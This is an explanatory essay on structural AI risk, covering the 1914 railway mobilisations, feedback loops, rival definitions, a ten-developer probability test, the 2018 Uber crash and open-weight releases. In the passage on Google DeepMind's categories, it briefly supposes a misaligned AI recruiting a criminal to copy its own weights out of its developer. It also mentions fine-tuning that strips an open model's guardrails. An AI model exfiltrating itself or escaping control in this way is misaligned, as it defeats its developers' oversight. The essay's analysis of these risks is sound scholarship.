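# Structural risk from AI: antecedent causes and feedback loops beyond accidents and misuse

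## Accidents, misuse and the harms that fit neither

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from the incentives and interactions among many actors and that changing one actor would not remove. The actors can be companies, armies, governments or ordinary users. None of them has to intend the harm, and the AI systems involved can all work as their designers meant them to. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sets out the idea in response to the habit of sorting the dangers of AI into either accidents or misuse.

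### Two familiar categories

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in a way its makers and users did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision instead of cleaning. The paper sorts such failures by where the design goes wrong. The designers may write down the wrong objective, as with the robot. They may have the right objective but lack the resources to check the system against it often enough. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns badly because it has too little data or poor data. The wrong-objective case is close to what researchers now call misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

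Misuse risk is the risk of harm from a person using an AI system for a harmful purpose. For example, a fraudster might imitate somebody's voice with a speech synthesiser that is working as intended. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveys such risks in computer security, physical attacks (with drones, for instance) and politics, including surveillance and targeted propaganda. Its definition of malicious use covers any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse slightly more broadly, to include unethical use in general, with malicious use as the clearest case.

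By 2019, the prevailing way to divide AI risk was into accidents and misuse. One reason is that each category had its own specialists. Machine-learning engineers worked on accidents, while people concerned with misuse looked to biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can be used for good or harm. The two categories also seem to cover every harm: either someone intended it, or no one did and the machine went wrong.

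But unintended harm does not always come from a machine going wrong. Brundage and colleagues left out of their survey the threats that arise when actors without malice interact, such as competitors cutting corners on safety to get ahead, but they called those threats real and urgent. A year later Dafoe, one of the survey's 26 authors, took up these threats with Zwetsloot.

*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical but plausible case. An AI platform correctly forecasts that in five years maize yields will drop by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. The price jumps, growers hoard their stocks, and exporting countries may ban exports, as large maize exporters did in the 2008 food crisis. The hundreds of millions of people who already have trouble affording food suffer most, possibly well before the harvest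 fails. The harm is not an accident, because the forecast was correct, and it is hard to call it misuse, because the growers were protecting their income.

### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that people usually explain a harm by its proximate cause, the last step in the causal chain before the harm. This is the system that behaved unexpectedly in an accident, or the person who misused the system in a case of misuse. People who look only at the last step tend to look for remedies there too, such as more careful engineers, software that is easier to interpret and harder to break, ethics guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't object to these measures, but they argue that the chain is often much longer and that every earlier link is another place to intervene.

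They described those earlier links using social scientists' distinction between structure and agency. Structure is the situation people act in, including the rules, rewards and rivals they face, and agency is the choices they make in it. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) explains the difference with a classroom example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes the best final paper and gets the A. Her effort explains why she got the A instead of Bob, but not why there was only one. If she had stayed in bed, another student would have got it.

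The same test works for risk. We can ask whether the danger would have gone away if one agent had behaved differently. Sometimes it would have, for example if a more patient engineer had caught the fault or a would-be attacker had never obtained the tool. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same, because whoever took that agent's place would face the same pressures. This assumption needs evidence in each case.

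Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Even if a skier triggered the avalanche, keeping that skier at home would have left the snow in place for another skier or a warm afternoon to set off. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose work Haslanger discusses, distinguished triggering causes, which make a process happen now, from structuring causes, which make it the kind of process that ends in this result. A full explanation includes both, and the choice of which to work on depends partly on how many possible triggers there are.

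If the risk comes from structural conditions, restraint by a single company or country may achieve little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that the actors often have to change their behaviour together, through shared norms and institutions. Within a country, legislatures and courts can make this happen through regulation and liability law, provided regulators have the money and competence they need. No comparable authority governs states, but the essay cites two treaties under which governments held off the unintended effects of a technology, at least for a time: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted engineers and ethicists to work with historians and social scientists, because many of the latter spend their careers studying how events such as wars can happen without anyone necessarily wanting them.

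### The railways of 1914

Their main historical example is war. By 1914 the large continental powers had conscript armies that could reach the frontier in time only by train. The train schedules depended on one another, so a government that began to mobilise had to do so quickly and completely. Germany's war plan also set a deadline. The General Staff expected to fight France and Russia together, so it planned to destroy the French army around forty days after mobilising and then send the troops east. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, describes a plan that fixed each day's destination in advance.

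The plan worked only if Germany mobilised faster than Russia. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, recount how the Russian government decided on preparatory measures on 24 and 25 July 1914 and tried to keep them secret. German intelligence noticed, and the generals in Berlin saw their head start shrinking by the day. Measures that Russia could describe as precautionary gave Germany a reason to act at once. Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, quotes A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this account, the railways helped to cause the war while working as their planners intended.

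Historians dispute how far that is true, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged. The timetables may have been less rigid than Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, claimed when he told the Kaiser that nobody could alter the arrangements. According to HistoryNet, the railway planners practised rerouting and rescheduling trains every year, and Moltke did not ask his railway expert whether a change was possible. Stein adds that in 1913 Moltke himself had cancelled the plan for a main deployment against Russia, and that Germany's political leaders explicitly approved the army's operational planning. Van Evera (1984) argues that railways, like barbed wire and the machine gun, favoured the defender, while Europeans increasingly believed that the attacker would have the advantage. If that is right, much of the harm came from a mistaken belief about the technology.

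Marc Trachtenberg accepts much of the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation. But he points out that governments had become interested in negotiating only because military preparations had made war look real, so the mobilisation schedules cannot be treated as an outside force that interrupted diplomacy. He adds that blaming military schedules has always had some appeal because it excuses political leaders. In a reply to Trachtenberg, Dale Copeland regards the order of the mobilisations as a distraction. He thinks Germany's leaders preferred a continental war, fought before Russia became too strong, to a local punishment of Serbia. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* traces the debate over a century in which no consensus lasted long.

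The illustration still works despite this, because it needs only the claim that a technology working as intended can make a war more likely. It is weaker evidence for the wider theory. If Moltke could have kept a second plan, a different choice by him in 1913 might have eased the pressure considerably, which would make the case look less structural than Taylor made it. Anyone who calls a risk structural needs to explain what would have happened if a single actor had behaved differently, and this is very hard to do for a one-off event such as the July crisis. A doubtful structural explanation may still be useful. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the historian Barbara Tuchman's account of inflexible mobilisation timetables mistaken, but credits it with considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

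### Two questions that join into a circle

Robert Jervis, who introduced the exchange on 1914, taught his students the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does best by refusing to cooperate, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Students sometimes asked, "Who put the people in this situation?" Jervis thought it a good question. Structures result partly from people's earlier choices and inventions.

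Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask both how AI systems affect structure and how structure affects AI systems. As an example of the first, a state that fears that AI-assisted surveillance could expose its hidden nuclear missiles has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. As an example of the second, Uber engineers had switched off the emergency brake in a self-driving car that was later in a fatal crash in 2018, because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles.

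They suggested looking for several ways AI could affect structure. A technology may blur the line between defensive and offensive moves, so that peaceful and aggressive actors become hard to tell apart. It may spread easily to people who would use it for harm, or add to uncertainty and misunderstanding. It may open new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance. It may also make a competition look winner-take-all. On Taylor's reading, the railways of 1914 would fit the first of these descriptions and perhaps the last.

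The answers to the two questions can also affect each other. AI changes the situation, the new situation alters how people build and use AI, and the systems they then build change the situation again. This is a feedback loop, in which the effects of a change come back to act on whatever changed first. In a reinforcing loop, they push it further in the same direction. The maize forecast could start a loop of this kind, because hoarding raises the price and a rising price is a reason to hoard. In a balancing loop, the effects counteract the original change. The forecast could start this kind too, because a high price also tempts farmers elsewhere to plant more maize, which in time brings the price down.

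Railways were part of such a loop before 1914. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, argues that they sped up the competition between states, even if they did not lead directly to war. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, traces the wider build-up. Russia reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster, which caught the attention of Berlin and Vienna. Germany enlarged its own army by laws of 1912 and 1913, and the 1913 law prompted France to lengthen conscripts' service from two years to three. Russia's legislature gave final approval to a large expansion programme on 7 July 1914. France and Russia had meanwhile agreed to build railways in Poland, and the German authorities were considering their own railway programme in response. The powers were competing mainly in trained men and speed of mobilisation, and new weapons mattered little.

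Stevenson is wary of the loop as an explanation. He argues that action and reaction describe a spiral but don't explain how it starts, which he attributes to Russia's recovery after its defeat by Japan and a series of increasingly acute diplomatic crises. Such spirals don't always end in war. A similar race between the European armies in the late 1880s levelled off into a fairly stable balance, with the powers readier to fight than they had been at the start.

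## How structural risk has been defined and classified

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective, a set of questions to ask alongside the usual ones about accidents and misuse. Other writers have since used "structural risk" as the name of a separate kind of risk. Treating it as a separate kind lets us ask how much of the danger from AI is structural and how much funding structural risk deserves. The first question has no answer if structure is a perspective, because any risk can be looked at that way.

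### Structure as a perspective

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue for a structural perspective on AI risk. They noticed that people used "structural risk" to mean somewhat different things. They didn't think this mattered to anyone who only wanted to point out that a technology can cause harm without malice or incompetence, but it matters more to someone deciding how much work on structural risk to support.

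Clarke and Whittlestone use "structural factors" to mean incentives that make people, including competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do something harmful. Because such incentives can contribute to accidents or misuse, they suggest asking how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They accept that one could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but say its boundaries would be vague. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) takes a similar view and adds that the risks may depend on one another, so treating one in isolation defeats the purpose.

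Clarke and Whittlestone also identify two groups of risks, which correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions. One is "AI risks with structural causes". It includes the Uber crash, because competition had led the engineers to disable the brake. Pressure on researchers to publish is another such cause, since it can spread language models to people who use them for mass misinformation. In a more far-reaching example, companies and armies hand over more and more control to AI systems because they cannot stay competitive otherwise.

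The other group is non-AI risks partly caused by AI, in which the last step before the harm need not involve AI. A nuclear war that begins because AI has made hidden missiles easier to find would belong here. So would monopoly, if AI gives large companies a bigger advantage by making it easier to coordinate work inside a company.

Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash was partly an accident and the misinformation is partly misuse, though the handover of control could happen without malice or incompetence. Allowing this overlap avoids many disputes about boundaries. But incentives of some sort lie behind nearly everything people do, so the perspective is informative only if we can tell strong structural causes from weak ones. Clarke and Whittlestone offer no method for doing this, and Clarke later doubted that the extra vocabulary was worth having.

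### Kilian's feedback loops

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, uses two categories similar to Clarke and Whittlestone's and adds a third. An antecedent structural cause is an existing incentive, norm or rivalry that makes a later AI harm more likely, as when a company releases a model before testing it thoroughly because it fears falling behind a competitor. An antecedent AI system cause is an AI capability or deployment that changes its surroundings in a way that makes a later harm more likely. For example, a widely available model might let people with little expertise design a biological weapon. The third category is deleterious feedback loops, which are harmful loops that reinforce themselves. Kilian lists these separately because they can turn a manageable problem into one that persists and grows.

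Kilian admits that sorting cases this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". For example, Kilian treats competition between AI developers as an antecedent structural cause, since it leads companies to release untested models, and also as a feedback loop, since each company's haste gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on which point in the loop we start from.

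The categories also differ in kind, since an antecedent cause is where a chain of events begins and a feedback loop is a form the chain can take. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops. If that is right, the presence of a loop can't distinguish some structural risks from others. It may be better to ask of every case what started it and whether its effects feed back into the cause. The second question matters in practice because removing the original cause may not stop a loop that already sustains itself.

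Kilian's definition of structural risk is also very broad. It covers the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI in society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. It is hard to think of an AI risk it excludes. In the May 2025 version, Kilian concedes that structural risks are difficult to disentangle and may be clearer as a perspective, but still proposes a set of underlying drivers and an index for tracking them.

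### Google DeepMind's definition

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines structural risk more strictly. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It divides risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Misalignment and mistakes together cover roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents.

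The remaining area, structural risk, consists of harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or by fixing one system's alignment or safety controls. Dafoe, one of the paper's 30 authors, and Zwetsloot made a similar assumption in their 2019 essay, that changing one agent often leaves the risk about the same. They used it as a reason to look at structure, but in this paper it is a condition that a harm must meet to count as structural.

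Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract them. The time condition separates structural risks from mistakes, in which the system produces harmful outputs so quickly that society around it barely changes. The paper's examples range from AI companions that draw people away from real relationships to a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities.

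The two descriptions sometimes conflict. One listed example is a dictatorship that becomes permanent with the help of AI surveillance, but a dictator presumably intends to stay in power. The condition about time is also hard to apply to sudden events. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which Kilian discusses, the New York stock market fell by more than a thousand points within minutes, partly because of trading algorithms. Traders had no time to counteract the crash, but regulators had had years to deal with the spread of algorithmic trading. Whether the crash qualifies therefore depends on whether we call the crash itself or the spread of algorithmic trading the cause. The definition based on changing one actor avoids both difficulties, so it is the better one to examine closely.

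Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They wanted to group risks that call for similar remedies, not to sort every possible harm into exactly one category. Defending against a hostile user takes different measures from defending against a hostile AI system, so they treat misuse and misalignment separately, even though one incident can involve both. For instance, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, out of the company. The developer would then need measures against both misuse and misalignment.

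The definitions of the four areas leave gaps, though the paper gives no comparable example of a harm that falls outside all of them. Misuse means a user acting against the developer's intentions, so if a developer builds an AI system to hurt people and it works as intended, the harm is not misuse. It is also not misalignment or a mistake, and it is not structural if the developer could have prevented it by behaving differently.

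### Why the paper leaves structural risks out

Shah and colleagues define structural risks but then set them aside, devoting the rest of the paper to misuse and misalignment. Their reasons are that structural risks form a much bigger category than the others, that each may need its own solution, and that they are harder for an AI developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions. They also think that people may disagree about what would count as a solution, and that settling this could take a broad political discussion. A developer can, at least in principle, assess misalignment by examining the model, but judging a structural risk requires looking at the world in which people use the model.

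Shah and colleagues set aside both structural risks and mistakes. For mistakes, they argue that severe harm is unlikely and that ordinary safety engineering can reduce it further. They make no such argument about structural risks, so leaving those risks out does not imply that they are small.

The decision to leave structural risks to others makes sense for a plan of technical research, since a company cannot create an international institution by training its models differently. Shah and colleagues still expect some of their work to help. If developers learn to align a model with any target they choose, governments could require models to follow rules that are difficult to state precisely. Shah and colleagues also call for agreement on safety standards, so that competitive pressure doesn't drive them down. Every large developer, including Google DeepMind, contributes to this structural problem.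 A developer's decisions about what to release and when affect structural risks even if it leaves those risks to others.

### A test with ten developers

Invented numbers make it easier to see how the test of changing one actor works. Suppose that ten developers are each working on a dangerous system, and that each has a 20% chance of releasing it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The chance of at least one release is therefore 89%:

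1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If one developer gives up the project, nine remain, and the chance of a release is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The overall risk has hardly changed, even though that developer was as dangerous as any of the others. If instead all ten continue, but a new law or a shared standard lowers each one's chance of releasing the system from 20% to 5%, the overall chance drops to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Eight developers would have to give up the project to reduce the risk by at least as much, and the remaining two would still leave a risk of 36%.

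The result changes if one actor dominates. Suppose the leading developer has an 80% chance of releasing the system and the other nine have 2% each. The overall risk is about 83%. If the leader drops out, it falls to 17%, but if any other developer drops out, it stays at about 83%. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this harm would usually not be structural, because one company could have prevented it. But if the leader's customers and investors then move to the second-largest developer, and its chance rises to 80%, the risk returns to 83% and the harm looks structural. To apply the test, we need to know who would take the missing actor's place. The doubts about 1914 were similar, since much depends on whether another chief of staff in Moltke's position would have kept a second plan.

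Real developers also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A single developer can matter a great deal by setting an example. If one company's public withdrawal led the other nine to halve their chances to 10%, the overall risk would fall from 89% to 61%, whereas in the original example it fell by less than three percentage points. Shared pressures make a single developer matter less. In an extreme case, all ten would release their systems in exactly the same circumstances, such as whenever investors became impatient. The overall risk would then be 20% with ten developers or with one, so removing one of the ten would not change it.

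It also matters whether we apply the test before or after the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the level of risk, which we can estimate in advance. Shah and colleagues ask whether a change in one actor would have prevented a harm. In the original example, if at least one developer releases the system, there is a 30% chance that exactly one does. In that case, that developer alone could have prevented the harm, even though stopping it beforehand would have lowered the risk by less than three percentage points. Investigators who study disasters one by one will therefore tend to find individual culprits, even when the danger was mainly structural.

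A more serious limitation is that the arithmetic leaves out incentives. If the ten developers were replaced with ten would-be attackers who had never met and had unrelated grudges, every number would stay the same, but most people would call that misuse by ten separate people. Even the small effect of removing one developer depends partly on the numbers chosen. With a 1% chance each, the overall risk falls from 9.6% to 8.6% when one developer gives up. That is about a tenth of the total, as we would expect from removing one developer in ten.

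The test therefore can't establish by itself that a risk is structural. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the harm to arise from interactions between the actors, which rules out the ten attackers. Whether it applies to the developers depends on why each has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous system. The risk is structural if each fears losing customers to the other nine, but not if they are careless for ten different reasons. Clarke and Whittlestone's question about incentives is more useful for telling these cases apart than any calculation, and the two approaches work best together.

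### Systemic risk

People often use "systemic risk" as though it meant the same thing as structural risk. In its general sense, systemic risk is risk to a whole system, such as finance or the information supply. The idea took shape in financial economics in the 1980s and 1990s, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026). Researchers drew on the bank runs of the 1930s, in which the failure of local banks set off failures across the financial system.

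Systemic risk concerns how far a harm can spread, while structural risk concerns what produces it. A case may involve both or only one. Hacker and colleagues describe a single language model that underlies hundreds of applications, so that a bias in it distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once. This is a systemic risk, but if correcting that model would remove the bias everywhere, it is not a structural risk by Shah and colleagues' definition.

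The EU's AI Act gives the term a narrower meaning. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products and services built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

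A systemic risk under the EU's AI Act need not be structural. The examples in Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, include deliberate misuse, loss of control over an AI system, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The code of practice that accompanies the Act specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A terrorist's use of one of the most advanced models to make a biological weapon would count as a systemic risk under EU law, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would classify it as misuse.

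The legal definition can also miss structural risks. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk has to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others to qualify, so a harm that older models cause just as readily would not count, however large. A model could stop qualifying when a more capable one appeared, even if people kept using it in the same way. They also object that the definition places the danger in individual models and leaves out the interactions among many models, which is the opposite of how economists study systemic risk in finance. Still, the Act may reduce some structural risks in practice because its duties apply to every provider of such a model at once, like the measure that lowered all ten developers' chances together.

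*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of the assessment that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It uses "systemic risk" in yet another way, dividing the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapter on systemic risks covers effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. The report puts all four systemic risks from the EU's code of practice in the other two categories, with biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

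This usage is closer to structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mentioned the loss of jobs to AI as a possible structural harm, and a single employer who refused to automate might do little to prevent it. But the chapter's two topics are areas of life that AI may affect, and they do not include competition between developers, which might help cause those effects. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright too. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

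Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate causes from effects more clearly. They define systemic risks as harms that no single actor intended, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared sense of what is true. They class competitive pressure separately, as a "risk amplifier", because it makes misuse, misalignment and systemic harm more likely. This comes close to treating structure as a perspective, since the same pressure to release a product early can contribute to any of the three.

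## Incentives and norms that make AI systems less safe

An antecedent structural cause leads to harm in steps. A pressure, such as a deadline or a professional norm, pushes people towards a certain design. The design weakens a safeguard, and later something happens that the safeguard would have stopped. Each step needs its own evidence, because engineers also weaken safeguards for good technical reasons. In the 2018 Uber crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, the last steps are very well documented, but the first are much less so.

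### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, mistakenly describe her as a passenger. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

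The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
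| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Predicted a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
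| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber's braking rules made things worse. In an emergency, the system first waited one second to check that the hazard was real and to let the operator take over, but it did not alert her that it was waiting. After that second, it braked at up to 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it only slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

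Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so with immediate hard braking the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed than the actual 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

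That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

### Would another operator have done better?

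Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road. But the risk of such a crash depends on how other operators would have behaved in the same situation.

The board's evidence suggests that many people in the operator's position would have been inattentive too. People are very bad at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 other operators breaking the rule against using phones. The company dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

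Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat. This person's main job was to log what the car did, but they could also notice hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Uber then moved the logging to a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, who had to look away from the road at times to use it.

The NTSB attributed these weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience of safety management. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Robert Sumwalt, the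 board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

### Where the pressure came from

The board also recorded Uber's reasons for each decision. Uber said it suppressed hard braking because false alarms would have made the car swerve or brake violently when there was no need. Uber and Volvo both said that the Volvo's braking was incompatible with Uber's system, since the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber said that using one operator per car instead of two allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Only this last reason is clearly about the pace of development, and the board's list of causes does not include commercial or career pressure.

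The evidence for such pressure comes from the press. According to 12News, internal documents obtained by The New York Times showed that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo, a competitor, had reported about 5,600 miles between interventions in California the year before, though the two companies were testing on different roads. The Times also reported that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the project, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Uber was planning to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

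*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (Templeton, 2018) summarises the most specific account, an investigation by Business Insider. Before a demonstration for Khosrowshahi, managers told the team to make the ride smoother and to allow no more than one obvious mistake per demonstration, so the team left hard braking to the operator. Business Insider drew on accounts from half a dozen people who worked at Uber at the time of the crash, and checked them against emails and internal documents. Uber's executives disputed the story at a staff meeting, but Khosrowshahi admitted there several times that the company had "screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*).

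Nine months before the NTSB published its report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented the braking decision as a product of these pressures. The two explanations are compatible, because a car that brakes for no reason is unpleasant to ride in, makes a bad impression on a chief executive, and is dangerous if another driver is following closely. One safety driver told Business Insider that three hours of being jerked around had left him with a pounding head and blurred vision. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, though not necessarily because the cars had braked hard. Templeton adds that "disabled" may be the wrong word, because Uber may never have had an emergency brake reliable enough to use.

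By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The technical obstacle was therefore real, but Uber could remove it once it had a strong enough reason to. This supports the idea that the company had traded safety for progress, although it doesn't show whether fear of competitors, fear of closure or inexperience mattered most.

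The case that pressure shaped Uber's decisions is stronger for the removal of the second operator. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change let Uber log twice as many miles with the same two drivers, which fits the reason Uber gave the board. A safety driver emailed the head of the unit with concerns about the change. Templeton points out that operators are easy to hire, so cutting their number makes sense mainly for a company that needs more testing within weeks.

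### The norm of publishing models

Kilian's main example of an antecedent structural cause is the norm of open-source publishing, which most of its followers regard as a virtue. Software developers have long published their source code so that others can use and improve it, and much of today's technology depends on this practice. Some AI developers have extended it to their models by publishing the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, study or adapt the model for a new purpose without the developer's permission.

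Publishing the weights also removes safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, block a user who seems to be planning an attack, and correct a fault for everyone at once. It loses these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. The only remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the new owner can train the model further. Kilian cites research showing that basic fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove all of an open model's guardrails.

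The developer cannot reverse the release either. It can't delete other people's copies of the weights or make them install a corrected version. This matters because testers may miss a capability or a fault that appears only after release. Kilian gives the example of a government that builds an open model into its defence systems without knowing about a critical fault. That government then depends on the developer's safety standards, and so does any other country whose networks connect to its own.

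Because releases are permanent, the risk accumulates. Suppose again that ten developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, but now in every year. The chance of at least one release is 40% in the first year and 92% within five years:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

As in the one-year example, a single developer's withdrawal makes little difference, lowering the five-year figure to 90%. A new norm that cut every developer's yearly chance to 1% would lower it to 39%.

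Defenders of openness reply that restrictions have their own dangers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that controlling who can have a model takes power away from individuals and benefits a select few. This is also a structural argument, because a world in which only a few companies and armies have powerful AI could be dangerous even if each of them tests its models carefully. Kilian accepts this concern as valid but replies that open release gives hostile states and criminal hackers the latest models at the same time as everyone else.

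The disagreement over open models is partly about how much they add to what an attacker could already do, and partly about whether anyone can hold the owners of closed models to account. A developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published, which is a good reason to test first. That reason is weaker if the companies that hold back use the delay to make their own position impossible to challenge.

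Kilian favours a degree of openness between the two extremes. A developer can give outsiders some access while its own staff and invited testers look for dangerous capabilities. Kilian objects to publishing the most capable general-purpose models without restrictions, but not to the open release of specialised systems for scientific research, which has been especially valuable.

### Liability, licensing and investigation

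A government can change the pressures on every developer in its country at once. Liability law does this by making companies pay for the harm they cause, so that omitting a safeguard becomes expensive. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*). Uber could have foreseen such a lawsuit in 2017, but it removed the second operator anyway. The threat of damages was not enough in this case, though one crash isn't evidence of how many others that threat has prevented. Liability would also be harder to apply to an open-weight model, because a court would have to divide the blame between the developer and whoever altered and used the model.

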